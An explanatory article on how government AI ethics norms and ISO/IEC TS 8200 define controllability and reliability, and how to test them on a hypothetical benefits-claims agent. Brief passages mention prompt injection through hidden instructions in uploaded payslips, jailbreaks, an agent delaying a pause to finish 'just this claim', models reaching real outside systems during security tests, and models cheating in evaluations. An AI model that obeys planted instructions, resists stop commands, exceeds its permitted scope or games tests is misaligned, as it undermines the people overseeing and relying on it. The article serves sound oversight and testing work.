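# Controllability and reliability requirements for AI systems in government ethics norms, and how they are measured

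## What do government ethics norms ask of AI systems?

Government ethics norms for artificial intelligence are principles that ministries, official committees or groups of states issue or adopt about how people should build and use AI. Most carry no penalties of their own. They cover privacy, fairness and accountability, among other things, and usually require that people stay in control of the system and that it work dependably. China's 2021 norms combine these two requirements in the phrase "controllable and trustworthy" (*kekong kexin*, 可控可信). The US Defense Department chose the terms "reliable" and "governable" in 2020.

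Controllability, reliability, robustness, trustworthiness and "governable" overlap in meaning but are not interchangeable. Controllability is the degree to which an authorised person or outside system can observe an AI system, change what it does and stop it safely. Reliability is the ability of a system to do what its users require without failure, for a stated time and under stated conditions. Robustness is the part of reliability that concerns how well performance holds up when inputs, tools or surroundings differ from normal. Trustworthiness, the usual translation of the Chinese term *kexin*, is broader and means that a system deserves to be relied on. The Pentagon calls a system "governable" if it can detect and avoid unintended consequences and people can disengage it or switch it off.

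In a hypothetical case, a public agency that pays housing and disability benefits uses an AI agent to process new claims. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools and acting on other systems. This one reads the application and attached payslips, looks the claimant up in the population and tax registers, applies the eligibility rules, writes to the claimant when a document is missing, and calculates the payment. It pays simple claims by itself and drafts decisions on the rest for a caseworker to sign or change. The agency's director reads that government AI must be controllable and reliable, and asks the project team whether their agent is. The team cannot answer because nobody has told them what would meet those requirements.

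### From principle to threshold

The demand that people must be able to stop the agent can appear as a principle, which states an intent, or as a law, which creates a duty that a court or regulator can enforce. Expert committees, ministries and alliances of states all write principles. Legislatures pass laws, and ministries make binding regulations under powers that a legislature has given them. A law might, for example, require the benefits agency to suspend automated payments when an inspector orders it to.

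A technical standard is a document in which experts agree how to build, describe or test something. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and national bodies publish standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. An indicator is an observable quantity or check that serves as evidence for a property. An indicator of controllability could be the number of seconds between a caseworker's stop command and the agent's last entry in the payment system. Test engineers usually devise indicators, and a standard may specify how to measure them.

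The threshold is the value the indicator must reach for the requirement to count as met, such as five seconds or less in 999 out of 1,000 trials. A regulator, a standards committee, the purchasing agency or the supplier has to set that figure and be accountable for it. The main ethics norms state a general intent but don't specify a figure.

### The wording of the main texts

Japan was early to propose such norms, presenting eight principles at a meeting of G7 ministers in April 2016. *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists human controllability of networked AI as the third. An expert group, the Conference toward AI Network Society, revised the list in its *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions* (2017). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members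 are mostly rich democracies, then adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and added a clause on overriding and shutting down systems in May 2024.

A Chinese expert committee issued eight governance principles in June 2019, which Stanford's DigiChina project translated into English in *Translation* (2019). The US Department of Defense announced its own principles in *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020). The Chinese committee then wrote the fuller Ethical Norms of September 2021. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated their opening articles in *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021). Also in 2021, NATO adopted six principles modelled closely on the American ones, and UNESCO adopted a recommendation on AI ethics addressed to its member states.

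| Text | On control | On reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Conference toward AI Network Society, Japan, 2017 | Developers should "pay attention to the controllability of AI systems" | A matter of security: operations run as intended and outsiders do not steer them |
| China's 2019 principles, translated by DigiChina | Systems should "continuously improve" controllability | The same verb for reliability, plus robustness and tamper-resistance |
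| Department of Defense, 2020 | "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" | "explicit, well-defined uses", with testing and assurance inside them |
| China's 2021 Norms, Article 3(IV), translated by CSET | Rights to refuse, withdraw and terminate; AI "always under human control" | Nothing specific |
| NATO, 2021 | "appropriate human-machine interaction", and disengagement or deactivation | Well-defined use cases, testing, certification |
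| UNESCO, 2021 | A human makes the final decision where effects are hard to reverse | Prevention of safety risks and of weaknesses open to attack |
| OECD, as revised in 2024 | People can override, repair or decommission a system safely | Systems function appropriately in normal use, foreseeable misuse and adverse conditions |

The American definition of "reliable" is narrower than the everyday meaning. The department promised that each capability would have defined uses and that testing would cover its safety, security and effectiveness within them throughout its life. The claim of reliability therefore applies only within an operating envelope, meaning the users, inputs, tools and conditions for which it is meant to hold. The department did not say what test result would be good enough. A benefits agent that misread one payslip in five would arguably comply if someone had defined its use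 and tested it, unless the word "assurance" in the definition implies a pass mark. NATO's version has the same structure but replaces "effectiveness" with "robustness" and adds national or NATO certification procedures. When NATO later revised its strategy, it left the six principles unchanged and called for more standards, assessment templates and test facilities to put them into practice.

The OECD principle is broader than the American wording, covering foreseeable misuse and "other adverse conditions" as well as normal use. Under the American wording, the benefits agency could perhaps define the agent's use as handling genuine documents and leave forged payslips out of the tests. Under the OECD wording it could not, since anyone who pays benefits can foresee forgery. But the OECD's standard is that systems work "appropriately" and pose no "unreasonable" risk, and two people can look at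 the same test results and disagree about both words. The recommendation does mention indicators, in a separate paragraph from technical standards. These are internationally comparable statistics on AI research and deployment, which help governments follow progress across countries but don't help anyone judge a particular agent.

The texts differ on who may control an AI system. The Japanese commentary of 2017 is more concrete than most later texts. It encourages developers to run experiments in a closed environment before release, and to check whether supervision and countermeasures (shutdown, disconnection from networks and repair) work. It also accepts that "humans or other trustworthy AI systems" might supervise. The Chinese formula of 2021, permanent human control, seems to leave no room for a second AI as the final controller. UNESCO's position lies somewhere between the two. People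 may choose to cede control in limited contexts, but that choice, and the responsibility, remain theirs. UNESCO would also let a person affected by an AI decision put their case to a named member of staff who can correct it, which is the provision closest to the daily work of a benefits office.

### Article 3(IV) of China's 2021 Norms

The fourth of the six basic requirements in Article 3 of the Norms is headed "Assurance of Controllability and Trustworthiness". It sets out what people must be able to do rather than how the system must perform. In CSET's translation, humans must have full autonomy in decisions, with the right to accept or reject a service that AI provides, to withdraw from an interaction at any time, and to terminate the system's operation at any time. The provision ends with its goal, "Ensure that AI is always under human control." It does not mention accuracy, failures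 or tests, and it does not separately explain *kexin*, the "trustworthy" half of the heading. Readers have to infer that people can trust a system because they are free to leave it or stop it.

The benefits agent shows how much the article leaves unsettled. The right to refuse lets a claimant ask for a human caseworker at the outset, so the agency must keep caseworkers who can decide a claim from scratch. Withdrawal halfway through is harder to handle, because the agent has already copied tax records into the claimant's file and perhaps calculated a provisional sum, and someone must decide what happens to that file. The Norms grant the right to stop the system to "humans" (人类) without specifying which ones. It cannot sensibly be given to every claimant, because one person could then halt payments to all the others, so it has to belong to a caseworker, a supervisor or the director.

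CSET's translation, "terminate", is also questionable. The full Chinese text, which China's Ministry of Science and Technology published as *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), uses the verb 中止, which in legal Chinese normally means to suspend something that may resume. Its homophone 终止 means to end something for good. The system's design depends on which is meant, because suspending the benefits agent requires the agency to preserve the state of every open claim so that work can restart without anyone being paid twice, while terminating it requires a way to hand all those claims to people. The committee may not have intended so fine a distinction in a general principle, but a tester would have to know which of the two to test.

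People could also have these rights while the system misbehaves. If the agent underpaid disabled claimants by a small amount each month, they would be free to withdraw but would see no reason to. The rights to withdraw and to stop the system help only people who know that something is wrong, and Article 3(IV) does not provide for telling them.

Other articles are closer to engineering requirements. Under Article 12, one of the norms for research and development, developers should improve the transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability of algorithms, and strengthen the system's resilience, adaptability and resistance to interference. They should also gradually make AI verifiable, auditable, supervisable, traceable, predictable and dependable. Much of this list comes from the 2019 principles, which included controllability only as a property of systems. In 2021 the committee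 made it part of a rule for developers and put human choice into the general provisions.

Article 12 calls only for improvement, using the verbs "raise", "strengthen" and "gradually achieve". A team that cut the benefits agent's error rate from 20 per cent to 19 would have raised its reliability, but the article provides no way to judge whether 19 per cent is acceptable for people who live on the payments.

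Under Article 15, suppliers are to monitor quality and may not sell products that fall short of quality standards. This is one place where the Norms rely on a standard that someone else must set. Under Article 16, suppliers are to give users a simple way to switch an AI mode on or leave it. Under Article 17, they are to prepare emergency mechanisms, guard against systemic failures and be ready to help "relevant parties" intervene in a system in accordance with laws and rules. This partly answers the question of who may stop the benefits agent, since it allows intervention by anyone authorised by the law or the agency's own rules. Under Article 19, those who deploy and use AI are to respect other people's right not to use it.

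### Rights, properties and duties

The norms mix people's rights, properties of systems and duties of institutions, often under a single heading. For example, a claimant's entitlement to a human caseworker is a right. An AI agent's ability to stop within seconds without leaving a payment incomplete is a property of the system. Testing that ability before launch, and keeping staff available who are authorised to stop the agent, are duties of the agency and its supplier.

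The right, the property and the duties each need different evidence. An inspector could check the right by filing a claim and asking for a person, but would need to run trials on the live system to check the property, and to read test records, contracts and staff rotas to check the duties. Meeting one requirement is weak evidence of meeting the others. An agency can have a working stop switch that no caseworker has permission to press, and a claimant may be able to reach a person even when the AI agent gets a third of its calculations wrong.

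Chinese official documents expressed the demand for control in all three forms within little more than three years. The 2019 principles treated control as a property of systems, and Article 3(IV) treated it mainly as a right of people. The Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) then called on governments to require research organisations to ensure that AI is always under human control. Depending on the document, assessing the same demand could therefore mean testing a system, examining how complaints are handled or checking what a ministry requires.

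The American "governable" principle has a smaller ambiguity of the same sort. The department commits to engineering capabilities "while possessing" the ability to detect unintended consequences and to deactivate systems that misbehave. This could mean that the system must have these abilities, in which case the benefits agent itself must detect that it is underpaying people. It could also mean that the department must have them, in which case a monthly audit by staff might be enough.

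### Who is bound

The Chinese Norms formally apply to anyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI, and they took effect on publication. But CSET's translators noted that the document specifies no enforcement method or punishment, and the OECD's policy database classes it as non-binding in its entry *Ethical Norms for New Generation AI*. The committee kept the job of interpreting the Norms and invited ministries, companies, universities and associations to write more specific ones. Procedures with more force, including the 2026 ethics review rules, came separately.

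OECD recommendations are not legally binding either. The organisation's Decisions bind its members, but it describes a recommendation as a political commitment that governments will do their best to carry out. Japan's drafters called their text "non-regulatory and non-binding soft law" because they considered the technology still too young for regulation. NATO's members "commit to ensuring" that their AI applications follow the six principles, but state that the principles do not affect or replace existing obligations.

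The American principles differ in kind because an employer issued them to its own staff. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies for Congress, says the Secretary of Defense adopted the principles by memorandum in February 2020 and the deputy secretary reaffirmed them in May 2021. They cover non-combat work as well as combat, so they would apply to a claims agent in a Pentagon benefits office. Staff have to follow such a memorandum as they would any other order. A claimant outside the chain of command has no obvious way to enforce it, and a later secretary can replace it with another memorandum.

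In January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy with a passage on "Responsible AI" that does not mention the 2020 principles. The strategy calls for models free of supplier restrictions on lawful military use, and for contracts that permit "any lawful use". It also requires officials to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with it. It lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to fast deployment, and gives a monthly board authority to waive requirements not based on statute. The 2020 principles are based on a memorandum, so on a plain reading the board could waive them.

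Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted that the department had not explicitly withdrawn its long-standing preference for meaningful human control, and predicted that commanders would interpret that silence differently. GAO's auditors still treated the principles as current policy in October 2026. However, officials acknowledged that projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026).

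The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill now before Congress, would write the 2020 principles into law for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it in June, and it went to the Armed Services Committee. It would require AI in these weapons to be consistent with the principles as they stood on 1 January 2025, so that a later memorandum could not weaken them. It would also require clear procedures by which trained operators can terminate and disable every function of a weapon. The bill would not cover the benefits agent. Because it incorporates the principles by reference, "reliable" would keep its 2020 definition, under which the department must test a system within its defined uses but has no stated score to reach.

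## What makes an AI system controllable?

In control theory, the mathematics behind autopilots and thermostats, a system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other. A state is the set of numbers that describes the system at one moment. Engineers can check this property exactly for a linear system, in which each new state is a weighted sum of the previous state and the latest input:

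$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t$$

Here $x_t$ lists the $n$ state variables at step $t$, and $u_t$ is the input that the operator chooses. The matrix $A$ describes how the system changes when left alone, and $B$ describes where the input enters. After $n$ steps the state is

$$x_n = A^n x_0 + A^{n-1}B u_0 + \dots + AB u_{n-2} + B u_{n-1}$$

The operator chooses only the inputs, so they can move the state only within the span of the columns of $B, AB, \dots, A^{n-1}B$. The system is controllable exactly when these columns span all $n$ dimensions of the state space, which means the matrix $[B \; AB \; \dots \; A^{n-1}B]$ has rank $n$. Taking more than $n$ steps doesn't help, because $A^n$ and all higher powers of $A$ are linear combinations of the lower powers.

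Suppose the manager of the benefits office tracks the backlog of open claims, $b$, and the weekly number of new applications, $a$. The manager can choose only $u$, the number of claims the office closes each week:

$$b_{t+1} = b_t + a_t - u_t, \qquad a_{t+1} = 0.9\,a_t$$

Here $B = (-1, 0)^T$, and $AB$ is also $(-1, 0)^T$. The matrix $[B \; AB]$ has rank 1 but needs rank 2, so the system is not controllable. The manager can bring the backlog to any level, but no choice of $u$ changes the number of people who apply.

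Now suppose that a long backlog discourages people from applying, so that $a_{t+1} = 0.9\,a_t - 0.1\,b_t$. Then $AB = (-1, 0.1)^T$, the rank is 2 and the system is controllable. The manager could reduce applications by keeping people waiting. The rank condition shows that this is possible, not that anyone should do it. It also assumes that inputs can be any size, but an office can close only a limited number of claims in a week.

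Control theory distinguishes controllability from observability, which is whether someone can work out a system's state from its outputs. A manager who cannot count a backlog can still act on it but doesn't know when to. AI standards tend to include observation in controllability.

### Reachable outputs of generative models

Researchers study the controllability of a large language model by defining the outputs they care about and looking for inputs that produce them, because the model can't be written as a pair of small matrices from which to compute a rank. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as output-controllable if, for every starting text and every possible output, some prompt can make it produce that output. There are far too many combinations to check, so the paper also defines a statistical version. A model is *k*-ε controllable on a dataset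 if, in at most a share ε of cases, no prompt of *k* tokens (word fragments) or fewer produces the target output.

"What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting" reports tests of three language models of the time, the largest with 40 billion parameters, on passages from Wikipedia. Prompts of up to ten tokens could make a model produce the passage's actual next token at least 97 per cent of the time, and any of the 75 most likely next tokens at least 85 per cent of the time. In some cases, a prompt of four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely next tokens the most likely.

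This result is mixed for a benefits agency. If short inputs can steer a model this far, anyone whose text enters the input can control it, including an applicant who hides instructions in an attached payslip. The leading technique at the time for finding such prompts also produced "jailbreaks", inputs that get a model past its safeguards.

Ordinary requests give much weaker control than optimised prompts. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) treated a conversation as a control process and examined which outcomes a user could reach from nearly every starting point. In one task, the user requested a story with a given formality score between 0 and 1, and after each attempt told the model both the requested score and the score it had achieved. The models often overshot the target despite this feedback, and none of the three small language models tested covered the whole range within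 five turns. When the first request included five examples, two of the three did.

A model can also cover the range without following requests. Coverage only requires that each score result from some request, even if a request for 0.3 produces 0.7. In a comparison of one model family at several sizes, coverage rose with size, but the largest version, with 14 billion parameters, still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores. On other tasks, such as producing an even or odd number, one of the small models was almost perfect. Current frontier models are much larger and may do better on formality, so the method probably matters more than these scores.

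The method works on any model, without access to its internals. For one starting point, the tester needs at least

$$m \ge \max\left(N, \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

conversations, where $N$ is the number of outcomes to distinguish, $p$ is the smallest probability worth detecting and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of missing an outcome. Suppose the agency wants to know whether typed instructions can put its agent on hold. There are two outcomes, held and not held. With $p = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the formula gives 757 conversations. A second formula gives the number of starting points. If "controllable" means that an outcome is reachable from at least 90 per cent of claims, and the tester allows 5 per cent for each of the two remaining kinds of error, it gives 57. The test would take 43,149 conversations for an overall confidence of just under 90 per cent. Even then it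 would show only that some instruction in the sample produces a hold, which is no guarantee that the word "stop" does.

The guarantee covers only the chosen inputs, starting points and measurement. If the agency adds a new type of claim, it has to test again. Cheng and colleagues concluded that controllability is fragile and that developers should test for it in each setting instead of assuming it.

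A more ambitious proposal would build control into the running system. In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) describe a generative model as a set of nested processes, from the mixing of tokens inside one layer up to the exchange of actions and responses with the outside world. A separate controller could measure a few relevant quantities at each level and correct them during operation, without retraining. Engineers control jet engines this way without a complete theory of combustion. They argue that retraining is also a form of feedback, but that it is slow and cannot anticipate every user and situation. Their informal definition of controllable AI requires a system to behave acceptably and avoid undesirable behaviour consistently. This definition combines controllability with reliability, but an agency needs to know about each separately, because a system that errs often may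 still stop on command.

The control-theory definition is also a poor fit for what governments want. An agency needs authorized people, and no one else, to be able to put the system into a few specific states, such as "paused" or "handed to a caseworker", from any situation. It does not want a system that can be steered into every possible state, because those include harmful ones, such as paying every applicant the maximum.

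### The ISO/IEC specification

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), also known as TS 8200, comes closer to meeting that need. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology, wrote this voluntary technical specification for companies, public agencies and other organisations. The Gulf states' standards body adopted it in October 2025 as GSO's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2025).

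Under the specification, a system can be controllable if it represents its states to a controller well enough for the controller to act, and if it accepts and carries out instructions that change its state. The benefits agent would meet the first condition, which is close to observability, if a supervisor could see which claims it was working on and what it was about to pay. It would meet the second if it paused when the supervisor told it to.

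A *controller* is an "authorized human or another external agent". It can therefore be software, as Japan's 2017 guidelines also allowed, but it must be external because, in ISO's terminology, an AI system does not control itself. If the benefits agent halts when it detects an odd payslip, that is useful but is not evidence of controllability. A separate program that monitors the agent and can halt it would count as evidence.

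The controller acts through *control points*, the parts of the interface where someone can apply a control. For the benefits agent, these might include a pause button, a limit on payments and the approval step before a decision letter goes out. The *span of control* is the subset of control points for a particular purpose. A caseworker stopping one doubtful payment needs only the hold flag on that claim. A supervisor stopping all payments needs control over the agent's access to the payment system. Giving every caseworker the larger span would let any of them halt the whole service.

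A *transfer of control* consists of *disengagement*, in which one controller releases a set of control points, and *engagement*, in which another takes them over. The transfer changes only who can act. When a caseworker takes over a claim from the agent, the claim stays as it was until the caseworker does something. If the agent releases a claim on Friday evening and the caseworker takes it over on Monday, nobody is in charge of a deadline that falls on Saturday. If the agent keeps its access after the handover, the agent and the caseworker may both pay the claim.

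A *safe state* is one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. ISO/IEC distinguishes being safe from working as specified. In its example, a credit system blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts that the applicant won't repay, which is a failure but not an unsafe state. The applicant's loss is arguably an "unwanted consequence", though, and a disabled claimant wrongly refused benefits would probably see the refusal as one. The agency therefore has to decide whose unwanted consequences count before anyone can test for a safe state.

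Designers should choose states that are meaningful to the business, last long enough to test, are visible to qualified staff and have defined ways to enter them. States such as "awaiting documents" or "payment on hold" can meet these criteria. But according to the specification, nobody can list every output of a deep-learning model in advance, so unidentified states can always exist. Uncertain states count as unsafe. The worst case is an *out of control state*, in which the system cannot receive or execute instructions, for example because it has lost its connection. If a change of state fails, the system can return to its original state and try again, but this helps only if the original state was safe.

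The *cost of control* covers the time, energy and other resources that an intervention uses, and its effects on the outside world. For a pause in benefit payments, it would include caseworkers' overtime and tenants' missed rent. Control counts as effective only if it works as intended, uses the correct span and has acceptable side effects. ISO/IEC lets the organisation decide which side effects are acceptable.

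ISO/IEC sells the 34-page document for 159 Swiss francs. The free preview stops partway through the clause on the characteristics of control, and the preview of the 2023 draft stops earlier, among the definitions. The public can read only the headings of the later clauses, including "Controllability levels of AI systems" and "Verification and validation". Verification generally means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation that it serves its intended use. The headings show that the verification and validation clause covers functional and non-functional tests, validation in retrospect and sample documentation, but not how many controllability levels there are, what separates them or whether any test has a pass mark.

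This limits how far outsiders can check an agency's claim that it follows the specification. *Contrôle humain de l'Intelligence Artificielle et normalisation technique* (Ho-Dac and Martinez, 2024) makes the general point that laws come from a democratic process and are free to read, while private bodies write standards by consensus and usually charge for them.

The introduction became softer as the committee revised it. ISO/IEC's original proposal called for transfers of control to be "easily executable" within reasonable limits of time and complexity, and stated that their effectiveness "needs to be tested". The 2023 draft said that transfers "ideally" stay within reasonable limits and that their effectiveness "can be tested", and the published text keeps both changes. An introduction sets no requirements, and the clause on requirements may be stricter, but the public part gives no specific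 time limit for a handover.

### Controllable by whom?

The specification describes what control involves and how it works, but ISO/IEC deliberately does not presuppose "who or what is in charge". A government that requires "controllable" AI has to specify who or what is in charge of it, since at least four parties could control parts of the benefits agent.

| Controller | Likely control points | Out of reach |
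|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Request for a human caseworker, withdrawal of the claim | Other people's claims, the agent's rules |
| Agency | Pause button, payment limit, approval step, access to registers | The underlying model and its updates |
| Developer | Model version, safeguards, access to the model | Payments the agency has already made |
| State | Legal orders to the agency or developer | Day-to-day operation, unless it runs the system |

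A user can have direct control over an AI agent. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used websites on a person's behalf. The user could hover over the agent's virtual browser and take control. This kind of control suits an agent that works for one person. A claimant is in a weaker position with a benefits agent, because it works for the agency and makes decisions about the claimant.

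The agency's control depends on its supplier. If the developer replaces the model, the agency can still pause the agent, but the agent may read payslips differently than before. The contract can help by giving the agency a fixed version of the model and notice of changes.

The state acts mostly through the other parties. Amo Alonso and Pavone recount that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told a leading AI laboratory to switch off two of its main models because of signs of a possible jailbreak. For the department, the models were controllable as long as the laboratory obeyed. A benefits agency whose agent ran on one of those models would have lost the agent without using any of its own controls. To keep paying people, the agency would have needed a second model or enough caseworkers to do the work.

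To judge whether a system is controllable, a tester needs to know who is supposed to control which functions, and whose instruction prevails when two controllers disagree. The rule may differ by function. For example, it would be reasonable to let any caseworker hold a payment but allow only a supervisor to release it.

### What controllability is not

**Human oversight** means that people monitor a system and may correct, override or stop it. ISO/IEC calls controllability a technical prerequisite for oversight. Controllability depends on features of the system, such as a pause button, while oversight also involves people, such as a trained supervisor with time to watch the screen. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), a draft standard, extends TS 8200 to human control and monitoring. Ho-Dac and Martinez note that European legislation before the EU's AI Act often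 required human control without defining its limits or tools, so operators, and judges in a dispute, had to work out what it meant. People may use good controls badly, so separate evidence is needed about how they supervise.

**Corrigibility**, a term from AI safety research, means that a system doesn't resist, evade or manipulate people who try to change it or switch it off. Controllability is whether those people can succeed. An agency could stop an uncooperative agent by revoking its access to the payment system from outside, but it couldn't control even a perfectly cooperative agent without a way to reach it. Controllability depends on corrigibility when the control point is an instruction that the agent itself has to follow. An agent that finishes "just this claim" before pausing, for example, is less controllable because it is less corrigible. ISO/IEC may touch on this when it lists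 "system defection" among the causes of an out of control state, although the committee could have meant a defect.

**Predictability** is how well people can anticipate what a system will do. A payment program that runs at midnight and that nobody can interrupt is predictable but uncontrollable. A supervisor can control an erratic agent that has a working off switch, but will find it hard to know when to use the switch.

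Some engineers do treat predictability as part of controllability. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades how well people can avoid harm when something fails, from C0 for the easiest cases to C3 for the hardest. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes a new calculation for cars that do more of the driving themselves:

$$C_u = \min(3,\; T + \Delta_P)$$

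$T$ is a class from 0 to 3 for transferability, the ease of handing over control, and $\Delta_P$ is a penalty for poor predictability. A car with a transferability class of 1 and a penalty of 1 would be in class 2. Adding the two makes sense on a road, where other people have to react to the car. For the benefits agent, the sum would hide too much, because an agency would want to know whether its problem was an unreliable handover or erratic decisions.

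***Zizhu kekong*** (自主可控), "independent and controllable", is a phrase from Chinese industrial policy. It describes technology that China can develop, supply and maintain without depending on foreign companies. *Zizhu* can also mean "autonomous", but here it refers to the independence of the country or its industry, not the machine. The 2021 Norms also use the word *kekong*, so readers may easily confuse the two uses. A benefits agent that ran on Chinese chips and a Chinese model could be *zizhu kekong* even if it had no pause button. If the agent ran on a foreign model, the agency might be able to stop it within a second, but the supplier or a foreign government could still withdraw the model.

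### Hard cases

Some AI systems need more than a stop command because stopping them abruptly can be dangerous. If a driverless car obeys a passenger's command to stop by braking to a halt in the fast lane, it endangers everyone behind it. The car's safe state depends on where it is. On a quiet street it may be a standstill, but on a motorway the car first has to reach the hard shoulder. A passenger who was reading needs time to take in the traffic before taking control, so the car has to keep driving until then. The car is controllable if an authorised person can send it towards a safe state from any situation it may meet, even when it cannot stop at once. The benefits agent has a mild version of this problem on payment day, when a full stop could leave thousands of people without money. A better control would block new decisions but let through payments that caseworkers have already approved.

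Irreversible actions shrink the set of states that a controller can still reach. Once the benefits agent has emailed a claimant's medical details to the wrong address, a caseworker can no longer ensure that no stranger reads them, however quickly the agent stops. ISO/IEC recognises that some side effects are permanent and advises organisations to consider them carefully. In practice, the control point has to come before the action, as an approval step or a delay. If outgoing payments waited in a queue until six in the evening, a supervisor could cancel a mistaken batch before then. The delay would make the agent more controllable, though no more accurate, and payments would go out later. If an action allows neither approval nor delay, the agency can control it only by denying the agent permission to take it.

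In another arrangement, the user can close a service but the agency cannot inspect it. Suppose a supplier runs a chat assistant that advises claimants on their applications and keeps the conversation records on its own servers. A claimant can close the window at any moment, which goes some way towards the right to withdraw in Article 3(IV) of the Chinese Norms. The agency can remove the link from its website, but it cannot see what the assistant tells people, so the arrangement does not meet the first of ISO/IEC's two conditions for the agency. If the assistant wrongly told claimants with savings not to apply, the agency would not know to remove the link. Users control the service in the narrow sense that they can leave. For the agency to control it, the supplier would have to give the agency access to the conversations and a way to correct the advice.

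## How can controllability be tested on the system itself?

The benefits agency can measure much of its agent's controllability without assessing its caseworkers' alertness or training. Testers can build a copy of the service with invented claimants, dummy registers and a payment system that moves no money, then use a script to send commands and record what the agent does. This test can provide six indicators: the share of stop commands obeyed, the time taken to reach a safe state, the work left half-done, compliance with changed instructions, actions outside the permitted scope, and the completeness of the logs.

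### Six indicators for the benefits agent

The share of stop commands obeyed is the number of trials in which the agent stopped, divided by the number of commands sent. The script should send the commands at random moments, for example while the agent is reading a payslip, between two register look-ups or just before a payment. It should also test every route that staff can use to stop the agent, because the rate for a button that cuts access to the payment system may differ widely from the rate for a typed instruction that the agent has to read and follow. "Stopped" needs a definition that a script can check, such as no further call to any outside system. Under that definition, an agent that replies "stopping now" and then sends one more letter fails the trial. An agent that obeys stop commands from anybody would score 100% on this measure, so the testers should also hide false stop commands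 in uploaded payslips and count how often the agent obeys them.

The time to a safe state runs from the command to the agent's last effect on the outside world, such as a letter, a register entry or a payment. The agency should report the longest time and the share of trials that exceed its time limit, because an average hides the slowest stops. If 990 stops take two seconds and ten take four minutes, the mean is only 4.4 seconds. These times don't show whether the agency chose the right safe state, since a full stop on payment day would be wrong even if it were fast.

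After every stop, a reconciliation program compares the agent's record of each claim with the payment system and the registers to find half-done work. It counts claims that are in no defined state, such as one that was paid without the agent recording the payment. The testers then restart the agent and count duplicates, because the Chinese Norms' verb for stopping a system may mean suspending it. For example, if the agent orders a payment of €640 and is stopped before it records the order, it finds no record on restart and pays again. Payment engineers have long prevented this by numbering each order and having the payment system refuse a second order with the same number. Reconciliation covers only records, so it would miss a claimant who received a letter asking for a document, took a day off work to fetch it and never heard from the agency again.

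If the agency wants to correct the agent without stopping it, the agent must follow changed instructions. To test this, the testers might lower the limit on automatic payments from €1,000 to €500 in the middle of a run, then count how many claims the agent processes under the old limit before switching and how many later payments stay within the new one. They should check again hours later, after the agent has read many long documents, to see whether the change has lasted. Success with a payment limit is weak evidence that the agent would follow a vaguer instruction, such as to treat irregular income more generously. If the payment system itself blocks anything above €500, the limit will always hold, which may satisfy the agency, but the test will have measured the payment system rather than the agent.

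To measure actions outside the permitted scope, the agency first has to list the tools, registers, records and recipients that the AI system may use. Testers then count every action that is not on the list and separate attempts that the access controls blocked from those that succeeded. They can also plant opportunities to exceed the scope, such as a colleague's working password in a shared folder. The count depends heavily on how many such opportunities there are, and it leaves out harmful actions that the list allows. For example, a system that may read the whole tax register can look up a claimant's neighbour without leaving its scope.

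Testing whether an agent's log is complete requires a separate record that the agent does not control. The payment system and the network gateway can each record the events that reach them. Testers then calculate the share of those events that also appear in the agent's log with the right time, claim and software version. This comparison misses events that pass through neither system.

Even when a log is complete, a search can also miss incidents by leaving out part of it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which a model had gained access to real outside systems during a security test, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth case. The company then scanned some 481 million transcripts, had Claude review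 9.2 million of them, and found nothing else as serious. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used a monitor program to count models' attempts to cheat in its tests, and it treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may also miss some attempts.

### Numbers from vehicle engineering

Car makers already quantify controllability. In class C1 of ISO 26262's controllability scale, at least 99 per cent of drivers or other road users can usually avoid harm when a vehicle function fails. In class C2, at least 90 per cent can, according to the standard's annex as quoted in Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*. In class C3, the share is lower still.

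A manufacturer that can justify a better controllability class has less development work to do. Engineers combine the class with the severity of the possible injuries and the time a vehicle spends exposed to the hazard to get a safety integrity level from A to D, where D brings the strictest development duties. EE World Online's *What are ASILs and how do they work?* describes the level as the product of the three factors, but the standard uses a look-up table. For a failure that could kill someone in everyday driving, class C3 leads to level D, C2 to level C and C1 to level B.

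The evidence for a class is less exact than the percentages. The annex gives examples of driving situations with assumptions about how drivers would react, but *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018) found it unclear how engineers should gather evidence for the class they choose. A C2 rating could be based on a trial with real drivers or only on a discussion in a meeting.

Unlike the six indicators, which measure how well the machine responds to people, the percentages in ISO 26262 measure how well people cope with a failing machine. The equivalent for the benefits office would be the share of caseworkers who notice a wrong award and correct it before the office pays it. Measuring that requires including caseworkers in the trial.

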